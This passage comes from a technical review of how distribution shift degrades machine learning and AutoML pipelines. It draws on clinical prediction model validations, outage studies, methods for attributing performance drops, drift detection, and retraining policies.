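Seegmiller and Preum summarize the result as a 73% average loss, meaning the share of comparisons lost. A model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin, so this figure doesn't show how far quality fell. In the notation used for pipelines, if $f_P$ is trained on the old prompts and $f_Q$ on prompts that match the new ones, the study measures how often $f_Q$ gives the better answer on $Q$. It doesn't measure deterioration, $R_Q(f_P) - R_P(f_P)$, because it never compares a model's performance on new prompts with its performance on old ones.

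Time had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the older model lost about 54% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. It lost more often as the gap between training and test grew. But the matched model trained on all the prompts up to and including the test month, so the two models learned from many of the same months. This makes it a milder test than the comparisons between users or places.

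The results for users and locations are surprisingly lopsided. By the similarity score, prompts from different types of user resemble each other more than prompts from different months do, yet the losses between user types are twice as high. Better training data for some users can't explain this, because every group serves as both source and target, so a group with better data would produce gains as often as losses. Repetition might explain part of it. Frequent users often sent variations of a template, so the matched model may have been trained on near copies of the test prompts, even though Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of its training data.

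### Do better models stay better?

An AutoML search ranks pipelines by their validation scores, so it matters whether the ranking survives a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models on familiar and shifted versions of the same task, mostly with images. In many cases the models lay close to a straight line, once the researchers had rescaled both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$:

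$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } Q) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } P), \qquad b > 0.$$

Suppose $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$. A model that is right 90% of the time on familiar data is then right 78% of the time after the shift, and one at 95% falls to 87%, so the better model is still better. If every candidate lay exactly on such a line, a search could pick the best pipeline for deployment using old data alone, although it would overestimate that pipeline's accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found a similar linear trend in the tables of TableShift.

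The relation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found it much weaker for the tissue images in WILDS and for some artificial corruptions of photographs. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) report cases where models that perform better on data from the training distribution perform worse on shifted data. They suspect that earlier studies missed such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models.

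Shortcuts are one reason for a reversal. Tamang and colleagues explain that a model trained to minimize its average loss may learn incidental features that correlate with the outcome. For instance, if one hospital stains its slides a darker purple and also treats more cancer patients, color helps predict tumors in the development data. The model that makes the most use of color gets the best validation score, but may do worst at a hospital with different stains.

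Even a strong overall correlation between validation and deployment accuracy may not help a search make its final choice. Suppose deployment accuracy equals validation accuracy minus a constant, plus a random deviation for each pipeline with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If two pipelines are 5 points apart in validation, the one with the higher validation accuracy is also better in deployment about 96% of the time. If they are half a point apart, this falls to 57%.

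The finalists in an AutoML search are often that close. Studies that include very weak and very strong models can therefore report a high correlation that may not hold among the last few candidates. For example, when agents predicted flight delays, the run that did best on 2006 flights was often not the best on 2007 flights. A validation score is usually good enough to rule out poor pipelines, but it is much less reliable for choosing among good ones when the data may change.

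### Medical models tested on new patients

The largest body of evidence about hand-built models comes from medicine, because researchers there often publish a formula that others can test on their own patients. Vargas-Brochero, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning as a Multifaceted Tool in Glomerular Diseases*, report that over 80% of validation studies in a large review found lower discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk) than the original study. They put the median fall in AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, at 11%.

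*External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) reports 2,030 tests on outside data for 1,382 models published between 1990 and early 2015. No one had tested 58% of the models this way. The median AUROC was 0.77 in the original studies and 0.73 in the later tests.

Wessler and colleagues calculated the 11% loss on only the part of AUROC above 0.5, the score for guessing. A model that starts at 0.77 and loses 11% on this scale therefore ends at 0.74, whereas taking 11% off the whole AUROC would leave 0.69.

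The figure of over 80% looks too high. Wessler and colleagues give 81% in their abstract, but their own counts point to a lower share:

| Validations | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported an AUROC | 1,685 |
| Matched or beat the original AUROC | 352 |
| Fell below the original AUROC | 795 |
| In neither group | 538 |

The abstract combines the last two rows into 1,333 validations with lower discrimination. However, the 538 are probably tests of models whose original AUROC was missing, so a fall can't be established. Without them, 795 of 1,147 validations, or 69%, showed a fall. The spread of the results supports this lower figure, because a quarter of the validations showed a gain of at least 2.7%, which is impossible if only 19% matched or beat the original. "About 70%" is therefore safer than "over 80%", and it still means that most models did worse on new patients.

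Vargas-Brochero and colleagues attribute the fall largely to overfitting, which probably explains part of it but not why the results depended so much on the patients. Clinicians working with Wessler's team graded how closely each new group of patients resembled the original one. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related groups, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. After adjustment for other features of the studies, distantly related groups still lost 9.8 points more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 18.8). An overfitted model should do badly even on patients much like the original ones, so the additional loss in distantly related groups points to shift.

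Scores were also higher when the same article presented both the model and its validation. In the 2019 review *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, 22 of the 32 validations came from the study that had developed the model, which may be one reason the review found a median drop of only 0.029 in a similar score.

A model that does well in one test can do poorly in another. Researchers tested the logistic EuroSCORE, a well-known formula for estimating the risk of heart surgery, 94 times. Its AUROC ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90.

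### When a lower score is not the model's fault

AUROC can fall even if a model's predicted risks remain exactly right. For example, a model that sorts patients into three equally large groups, with correctly predicted risks of 5%, 20% and 50%, has an AUROC of 0.77. If a clinical trial enrolls only the two higher-risk groups, in equal numbers, the predicted risks are still exactly right, but the AUROC is 0.66 because the trial excludes the patients who were easiest to tell apart from the others.

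Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, separated this effect from genuine errors. They tested 104 published models on patient records from clinical trials, in 158 combinations of model and trial. For each combination they calculated the score the model would get on the trial's patients if all its predicted risks were right. The total fall then divides into two parts:

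$$C_{\text{original}} - C_{\text{trial}} = \underbrace{(C_{\text{original}} - C_{\text{if right}})}_{\text{narrower mix of patients}} + \underbrace{(C_{\text{if right}} - C_{\text{trial}})}_{\text{wrong predictions}}.$$

The median score fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About half of the loss came from covariate shift, which makes patients harder to rank without making the model wrong. The other half can come from concept shift, overfitting, or a formula that was never accurate for this kind of patient. Trials enroll selected patients, so the loss from covariate shift may be smaller in ordinary hospitals.

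Gulati and colleagues checked whether using each model to decide whom to treat would beat treating everyone or no one. For 91% of the models, it would have been worse at some plausible risk threshold. Adjusting the models to the new patients greatly reduced the risk of harm.

### A sepsis model in hospital use

Most of those formulas were tested on stored research data. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis warning model sold by Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center.

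Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the researchers used for alerts, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

This is a silent failure by most standards, and no AutoML system is known to have been involved. But the study doesn't prove that distribution shift caused it. Epic had developed the model on records from three other health systems, where the patients and the way staff recorded their care could have been different. Researchers also define sepsis in several ways, and a model trained on one definition will score worse on another. Epic's original figures may also have been too high. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to score the model on the old and new patients using the same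 definition of sepsis.

Many research models are never deployed, so they never get the chance to fail in this way. Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024), in *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, cite an estimate that hospitals have put 10% or less of published tools into practice. Their own model for patients with chronic bowel inflammation used prescriptions as an input, but the hospital's systems didn't supply new prescriptions in real time, so the team had doctors enter them in a form. If nobody had checked before launch, the deployed model would have lacked an input that was always present in development.

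### How often shift causes failures

The best-known count of failures is *How ML Breaks* (2020), a talk in which Papasian and Underwood examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They sorted the outages by whether machine learning was involved in the cause and by whether the cause lay in running the pipeline across many machines. Most had causes that weren't specific to machine learning and had more to do with the distributed system.

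Later accounts give figures for the causes of the outages. Huyen's textbook *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) reports that 60 of 96 outages, or about 63%, were not directly related to machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, attributes about 30% of the outages to problems inherent in machine learning and 40% to those inherent in distributed systems. Her examples of common failures include overloaded servers and new software versions that nobody had checked properly.

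The remaining 37% or so is neither an estimate of the share of failures due to shift nor an upper limit on it. A change in customers and a bug in the training code would both count as machine learning problems, while a late data feed might count as a distributed-systems problem even though it changes the model's inputs.

People also notice outages, whereas a silent failure may never be recorded. Underwood (2021) explains in later slides that model quality is hard to monitor and that the public is often the first to detect an incident. Counts of outages therefore probably understate shift. The medical studies have the opposite bias because they are designed to find shift by testing models on new groups of patients.

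Engineers who maintain deployed models treat changing data as routine. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 18 of them in fields such as self-driving cars and finance. Many simply retrained their models on fresh data. They also took turns being on call, returned to an earlier model when a new one performed badly, and wrote rules to block obviously wrong outputs. The interviews describe how engineers handle problems but don't measure how often distribution shift causes them.

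*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the same study, reports that the work after launch needed more human effort than building a model, although the researchers had expected it to need less. Whole teams repeatedly did manual work to keep a model in use, and much of what they knew about their pipelines was undocumented.

### Automated and hand-built pipelines compared

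Most of the ways distribution shift breaks a pipeline don't depend on automation. The table separates effects that researchers have measured from those that people have only argued for.

| Mechanism | Does automation change it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between inputs and outcomes changes | No, a fixed pipeline of either kind becomes outdated | Measured for both kinds, in separate experiments |
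| Columns disappear | Only if the software handles gaps differently from a person | Measured for models that researchers chose; argued for AutoML |
| Live code computes a column differently | Perhaps less often, if the software exports the whole pipeline | Engineers found such bugs in hand-built systems; the benefit of exporting is argued |
| The best validation score belongs to the wrong pipeline | A search compares more candidates | Selection error measured in automated searches; no comparison with people |
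| Nobody questions a random split or an average score | More likely if users accept the defaults | Argued |
| Nobody maintains the pipeline after launch | More likely if users have no engineering team | Argued |

The first three rows concern the finished pipeline, whether a person or an AutoML system chose it. The cardiovascular models are a large-scale example. Most were regression formulas developed before AutoML was in common use, and most still did worse on new patients.

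Automated selection matters more in the fourth row, though it differs from manual work only in degree, since analysts also keep the model with the best score. A search tries hundreds of candidates, so it is more likely to find a pipeline that scores best because it relies on a shortcut in the development data. The longer search is still useful if the validation ranking holds after the shift.

The argument about human review is plausible but easy to overstate. The engineers in the interview study caught problems through on-call work and their own knowledge of the data. A small firm that buys an AutoML service to avoid hiring such engineers loses this protection, but a large company can keep most of it by running its AutoML pipeline under the same on-call rotation as its other pipelines. Hand-built models don't guarantee careful review either. Poddar and colleagues note that the engineer who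 deploys a hospital model typically knows little about the decisions its developers made. If those decisions exist only in someone's memory, an automated search with saved settings may be easier to check and repeat.

A fair comparison would also have to consider both how much performance fell and the error rate after the shift. If an AutoML pipeline's error rises from 8% to 15% and a hand-built pipeline's rises from 12% to 16%, the automated one has deteriorated more, but a lender would still be better off with it. The Munich hospital's studies come closest to such a comparison, but they included too few deaths to be conclusive.

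## How can one tell whether shift caused a failure, and what reduces the risk?

A pipeline that does badly after launch may have met different data, or it may have been bad from the start. The causal question is whether it would have met its target if the deployment data had matched the development data. If a lender can tolerate an average loss of $c$, distribution shift caused the failure when

$$R_P(f) \le c < R_Q(f).$$

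People often check only the second inequality. To check the first, the lender has to score the pipeline on old loans that weren't used to build it, because the validation score may overstate its performance. The lender also has to rule out other causes.

| Rival cause | In the loan case | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The search kept a pipeline that suited the validation rows by luck | Score it on unused loans from the old period |
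| Leakage | The file includes late payments that happened after the loan | Rebuild each old row as it stood on the application date and score again |
| Code fault | The live system averages income over the wrong months | Run the same applications through both versions of the code |
| Lack of resources | A large batch exceeds the memory limit | Run the same batch in smaller parts |
| Badly chosen target | The model predicts default within three months, but most losses come later | Work out what the lender would have earned with perfect predictions |

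A code fault in the live system also changes the distribution of the recorded inputs, so it counts as distribution shift under a broad definition. The lender still needs to know whether its customers or its records changed, because the remedies differ.

### A hospital that made the comparison

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues separated these two causes at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model predicts which patients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They trained it on a research database's records of 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017.

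From July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored current patients every day from live records, but only the researchers saw the scores. Afterwards, they extracted the same year's records from the research database and ran the model on those too.

| Source of the records | Period | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Research database | 2019–20 | 0.778 |
| Research database | 2020–21 | 0.783 |
| Live system | 2020–21 | 0.767 |

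The first two rows use the same data system in different years, and the last two cover the same patients through different systems. The total fall therefore splits into

$$0.778 - 0.767 = \underbrace{(0.778 - 0.783)}_{\text{time: } -0.005} + \underbrace{(0.783 - 0.767)}_{\text{data system: } 0.016} = 0.011.$$

On these figures, the change of year did not reduce performance, and the live data system caused the whole fall. But only 188 patients developed the infection in the live year, and the 95% confidence interval for the total fall runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the fall could also be due to chance.

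To find the columns responsible, the researchers replaced one group at a time in the live data with the version from the research database. In the first half of the trial, replacing the columns on past medication, which the live system had to assemble from two sources, raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Engineers may not be able to recover all of this difference, because the research database sometimes includes information that staff entered or corrected after the model made its prediction.

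The AUROC is a more useful guide here than the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. The Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 between the years and only slightly further, to 0.189, with the live system, which would suggest, unlike the AUROC, that time was the main cause. But the model's scores were far from true probabilities in both years, as predicting a risk of 0.7% for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.007.

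### Splitting a drop in two

When the records are sound, the next question is how much of the drop comes from a different mix of cases and how much from a different relation between inputs and outcomes. Let $r_P(x)$ be the pipeline's average loss in development on cases with inputs $x$, and $r_Q(x)$ its average loss on such cases in deployment. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the inputs, then

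$$R_P(f) = \int r_P(x)\,p(x)\,dx, \qquad R_Q(f) = \int r_Q(x)\,q(x)\,dx.$$

Subtracting the first from the second, then adding and subtracting $\int r_P(x)\,q(x)\,dx$, gives

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{\int r_P(x)\left[q(x)-p(x)\right]dx}_{\text{inputs change}} + \underbrace{\int \left[r_Q(x)-r_P(x)\right]q(x)\,dx}_{\text{relation changes}}.$$

The first term changes the inputs while keeping $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed. The second then changes $P(Y \mid X)$ on the new inputs.

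The earlier loan pipeline was wrong for 10% of salaried and 30% of self-employed applicants when 90% of applicants were salaried. This time, half of the new applicants are self-employed, and a recession has also raised the error rates to 14% and 40%. The lender can calculate the overall error for each of the four combinations of old or new applicant mix and old or new error rates.

| | Old mix of applicants | New mix |
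|---|---|---|
| Old error rates within groups | 12% | 20% |
| New error rates within groups | 16.6% | 27% |

The error rises by 15 points, from 12% to 27%. Changing the mix first adds 8 points, and the recession then adds 7. In the opposite order, the recession adds 4.6 points and the mix 10.4. The results differ by 2.4 points because the recession hurt predictions more for the self-employed, who are now a larger share of the mix. Neither order is the correct one, so anyone who attributes 7 points to concept shift should state which order they used.

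The calculation requires outcomes from both periods and some overlap in the kinds of applicants. If the old file had no self-employed applicants, for example, nobody could fill in the top right cell.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with poor overlap by comparing the two relations only on cases common to both datasets. They define a shared distribution with density

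$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is close to zero wherever either dataset has few cases. The drop then has three parts: moving from the old inputs to the shared ones, changing the relation on the shared inputs, and moving from the shared inputs to the new ones. In the loan example, the shared distribution is 79% salaried and the parts are 2.1, 5.2 and 7.6 points. A group that appears only in deployment has no weight in the shared distribution, so its losses fall into the third part.

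Real tables have too many columns for such groups, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones by their inputs. With equal numbers of old and new rows, they weight each old row by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new row by the estimated probability that it is old. Rows that the classifier can't confidently label as old or new therefore count most. These weights have an upper limit, whereas ordinary importance weights can become very large.

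They tested the method on census data with a known shift. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there but 61% of the time in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. The method attributed much of the loss in accuracy to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A large loss attributed to a changed relation can therefore mean that an important column is missing, and collecting that column may cost less than collecting new outcomes.

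Two further tests used training data with too many people aged 25 or under. When the data had no older people, the third part was the largest, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were only underrepresented, the first part grew, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

A remedy that reduces one part of the loss can increase another. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a satellite-image classifier to represent old and new images as similarly as possible. The method reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed relation between the representation and the label. The classifier did no better on new images than one trained the usual way.

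An average can also hide a large loss in a small subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore applies the two-part split to subgroups. The user decides in advance how large a subgroup and its loss must be to matter.

### Assigning the drop to particular changes

"The inputs changed" is too vague to act on when a table has hundreds of columns. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the data into more parts with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. In a hospital, for example, age might affect vital signs, and both might affect the risk of death. The joint distribution is then the product of one factor per variable:

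$$P(v_1,\ldots,v_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\left(v_i \mid \text{direct causes of } v_i\right).$$

The method estimates how performance would change if only some of these factors took their deployment form. The answer again depends on the order of the changes, so Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values, which average over every order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

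Here $S$ is the set of factors changed before factor $i$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the change in loss when only those factors have changed. In the loan example there are two orders, so the mix of applicants gets (8 + 10.4)/2 = 9.2 points and the recession gets (7 + 4.6)/2 = 5.8. The shares always add up to the total drop. With 20 factors there are about a million combinations, so the method has to approximate.

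Someone has to supply the causal graph, because one generally can't determine causal direction from data alone. The same fall in performance could come from a disease becoming more common, which produces more symptoms, or from a change in the inputs that determine an outcome. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example in which these two cases produce exactly the same loss but require different attributions. Their method also assumes that the dataset includes every variable in the graph and that the deployment values fall within the range seen in development.

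The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on four in the South. To create a known shift, they removed many older patients from the training data. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, of which the method attributed 0.0108, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the rise by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients, either alone or together with the original training data. The result confirms that age mattered, but the true share of the rise due to age is unknown.

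*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to nnU-Net, software that configures its own pipeline for outlining structures in medical images, so it is one of the few attribution studies close to AutoML. The data came from 53 patients with multiple sclerosis at four hospitals, and seven experts outlined the brain lesions.

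| What changed | Loss assigned to annotation | Loss assigned to image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| The expert who drew the outlines | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| The hospital | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

The expected cause gets the larger share both times, but the spread is wide and the researchers had no true shares to compare with. A loss from annotation may not come from a fault in the pipeline either. If a second expert draws larger outlines around the same lesions, the score falls even though the pipeline's output is unchanged.

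A full causal graph is often hard to obtain. According to *ShapShift* (2026), a later method by Feng and colleagues only requires dividing the columns into two sets.

### Causal system maps

These methods start from the recorded table, so they can't trace a fault back into the software that produced the table. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the software to the causal graph. The resulting map shows how data pass between parts of the system and which settings and conditions affect each step, such as the model version or the age of a table.

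Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and then chooses whom to contact and what to offer them. If the ranking of offers suddenly changes, engineers would search in three stages:

1. They find the part of the system where the change began. If the predictions are stable but the choice of customers is not, the cause may be a new contact policy.
2. They look inside that part for a fault, such as a failed job or an error in reading activity logs.
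3. If they find none, they check whether something outside the system, such as a service outage, explains the change in customers.

The search can fail to find the cause because the map may omit a fault or an outside event. Leest and colleagues present this as a research plan and report no experiments, so the work needed to build and maintain a map is unknown.

### Counterfactual model testing

In October 2026, Leest and colleagues published a more concrete method, which they tested. It estimates how well a model is doing before any new outcomes arrive, by recreating the new conditions on old data with known outcomes. The steps are:

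1. Record how the system produced each row, for instance whether a join succeeded, how old a table was and which version of the code ran.
2. Compare these records between the old and new data to find faults.
3. Reproduce each fault on the old rows. If a join now fails for half of the users, remove the joined columns for a random half of the old users and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does.
4. Reweight the old rows to match the new population, using only columns that the faults haven't affected.
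5. Run the model on the altered rows and score it against the known outcomes.
6. Undo one fault and score again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing it.

In the third step, the operator of the music service with the failed join would see that the model predicts 26% of the old users will leave, although the file shows that only 12% did. The operator would learn about the error without waiting for new departures.

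Leest and colleagues tested the method on the 12 publicly available TableShift datasets and on three datasets in date order, covering subscription churn, taxi trips and loan defaults. They used linear models, boosted trees and neural networks. The populations already differed between the old and new data, and the researchers added six kinds of fault:

- One column was missing for 50% or 100% of rows.
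- A failed join removed a group of columns for 25% or 50% of rows.
- A table of past activity was 7 or 14 days out of date.
- A live stream of events fell up to 10 or 20 minutes behind.
- One column changed its categories, scale or limits.
- A software update changed several columns together for half of the rows.

They applied each kind of delay only where it made sense, the first to churn and the second to taxi trips. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of their performance estimates when columns were missing or joins failed.

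| Data and measure | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Reproduce faults only | Faults and population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, F1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Churn, F1 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Loan default, F1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Loan default, accuracy | 6.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both kinds of change gave the best estimate except for the F1 score for loan defaults, where assuming no change was slightly better. Even the best estimate for churn was off by almost 7 points, which is too much for an operator who needs to detect a small decline.

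The method was better at estimating the gain from a repair. On churn data with missing columns, the average error in the estimated gain was 1.6 points of F1, compared with 2.4 without accounting for the change in population. Accounting for that change reduced the error in every combination of dataset, fault type and measure.

They also followed one churn model for 12 simulated weeks with five faults. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little, and fixing the codes for payment types would have helped more. In week 12, replacing an outdated table would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have caught fewer departing users. The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. The researchers don't know why the share rose.

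The tests favored the method, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method a list of the ones that had occurred. When they introduced four at once and listed only some, the estimates were worse but still useful. The reweighting also assumes that users with the same values in the unaffected columns behave as before. If they don't, the method can miss the resulting concept shift.

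### Detecting a shift

Attribution starts after someone suspects a problem. The simplest alarms compare one column at a time, using a test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov or a measure such as the population stability index. For a column divided into bins, with old shares $P_i$ and new shares $Q_i$, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (P_i - Q_i)\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

A common rule treats a population stability index above 0.25 as significant drift. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 20%, the index is 0.08. If the share rises from 10% to 50%, the index is 0.88.

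Tests on single columns miss changes in how columns combine. Suppose young applicants used to ask for small loans and older ones for large loans, and the pattern reverses. The distributions of age and loan size may each stay the same, but a classifier trained to tell old rows from new ones can detect the reversal. The operator should first remove columns such as the date or loan number, which would identify the period even if nothing else had changed. The operator then trains the classifier on part of the combined data and tests it on the rest. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two periods, while a high AUC means they differ.

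The classifier also helps find the columns that changed. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, age was the most important column in their classifier.

A shift that either method detects may be harmless. If the pipeline is wrong for 12% of applicants in every group, its error rate stays at 12% however the mix of groups changes. In the Michigan study, 116 of 8,070 columns changed significantly between the two years, but the AUROC on database records rose slightly.

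A harmful shift can also leave the inputs unchanged. Shankar and Parameswaran give the example of a model that predicts large tips for taxi drivers. In a recession, the same riders may take the same trips but tip less. The model's inputs and predictions then have the same distribution as before, so any test based on them raises an alarm no more often than it would without a shift. Better statistics can't solve this, because only the actual tips show the change.

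Shankar and Parameswaran suggest estimating accuracy without outcomes by weighting the old results for each group of trips, but very narrowly defined groups may contain no old trips. Like any importance weighting, this estimate does not account for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

Monitoring the error rate avoids the problem if outcomes are known soon enough. A random sample of 200 labelled cases can be enough. At that size, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so an operator could distinguish it from an earlier rate of 12%. A doctor might be able to label 200 images in a few days, but a lender can't find out early which borrowers will default.

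### Safeguards in order of use

No single measure covers both data faults and changes in the population, so operators need several.

| Measure | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Before the pipeline processes a batch | Wrong values can look plausible |
| Silent trial | Before anyone acts on the predictions | Conditions can change after the trial |
| Monitoring | From launch onward | Concept shift is invisible until outcomes arrive |
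| Retraining | When the new data are sound and the pipeline's design still suits them | It can build faults into the model |
| New AutoML search | When retraining the old design is not enough | The new pipeline can be worse |
| Fallback | When predictions are missing or unreliable | Someone has to prepare it in advance |

Data checks should cover both the data the pipeline will learn from and the data it will score. At Meta, Shankar and colleagues built a system to stop retraining when a dated portion of a dataset is badly corrupted. It summarizes the quality of each portion and compares it with other portions. Some columns are almost always corrupted, so it is hard to decide how much corruption should block retraining in order to keep broken models from going live without letting models go out of date.

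In a silent trial, the pipeline makes predictions on live data, but people continue to decide as before. In the Michigan trial, a year of data, with 188 infections, was not enough to establish whether the AUROC had fallen. But comparing the live and database scores for the same patients does not require outcome data, so it can reveal faults within weeks. The scores differed by more than 0.5 in 46 hospital stays. In 41 of these, the live pipeline had failed to run on many days of the stay, which could have been mistaken for inaccurate prediction.

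A trial doesn't show what happens once people act on the predictions. If the company in the causal-map example changes whom it contacts, the model will rank offers for a different group of customers from the one it learned from.

### When to retrain

Many operators retrain on a schedule. Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, built a system that retrains only when a combined drift score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

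$$w_1 D_{KS} + w_2 D_{KL} + w_3\,\text{PSI} + w_4\,\text{MMD} + w_5\,|\Delta\text{Acc}| + w_6\,|\Delta F_1| > \tau.$$

The first four terms measure differences between the old and new inputs. $D_{KS}$ is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same values. The last two terms are changes in accuracy and F1 score. The user chooses the weights, $w$. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system adds the new data to the old, retrains the model, tests the code and model automatically, and submits the result for review before release.

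They tested it with a neural network on seven anomaly-detection datasets, including credit-card fraud and network attacks, and compared it with three simpler policies.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost | Times retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.69 ± 0.20 | 54.8 | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 160.6 | 3 |
| Combined score | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 108.1 | 1.4 |

The third policy, retraining after any detected shift, was as accurate as the fixed schedule and cost 130.5. Retraining based on the combined score cost 33% less than the schedule and 17% less than retraining after every detected shift, but made the model no more accurate than either. Accuracy is a poor measure for some of these datasets. In the credit-card data, 0.2% of cases are anomalies, so a model that labels every case normal is right 99.8% of the time.

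The trigger has weaknesses too. The formula uses the size of a change in accuracy but not its direction, so an improvement can set off retraining. The last two terms need outcomes, so a lender would have to rely for months on the first four, which can't detect changes only in $P(Y \mid X)$. Katalay and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms could still cause unnecessary retraining.

Unnecessary retraining costs money, but retraining on the wrong data can leave the operator with a worse model. This can happen in several ways:

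- **Faulty records.** The model learns the fault as if it were normal, and does badly again after engineers repair the data.
- **Too few new cases.** In the intensive-care example, a model trained on 250 new patients did worse than one trained on a better selection of old patients.
- **A temporary change.** By the time the new model goes live, the old conditions may have returned.
- **Incomplete outcomes.** If a lender counts every loan that hasn't yet defaulted as repaid, the new model will underestimate the risk.

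The operator should first repair or exclude faulty data, then compare the old and new models on recent cases that neither was trained on. If the new model isn't clearly better, the old one can stay in use. The same comparison applies after a new AutoML search, which adds the risk of choosing a worse design.

A fallback limits the harm until a repair or a better model is ready. The operator might return to an earlier model, use a simple rule, or send uncertain cases to a person. Leest and colleagues also recommend warning anyone who uses the predictions. If the credit bureau stops supplying late payments, for example, the lender could fall back on a second pipeline trained without that column. If the main pipeline's error rose from 12% to 20% and the second pipeline's error on the new applicants were 16%, the second would be the better choice until the column returned. The lender has to build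 and test the second pipeline before the column disappears, and should then check it on the same new applicants, because a shift that harms the main pipeline may also harm the fallback.
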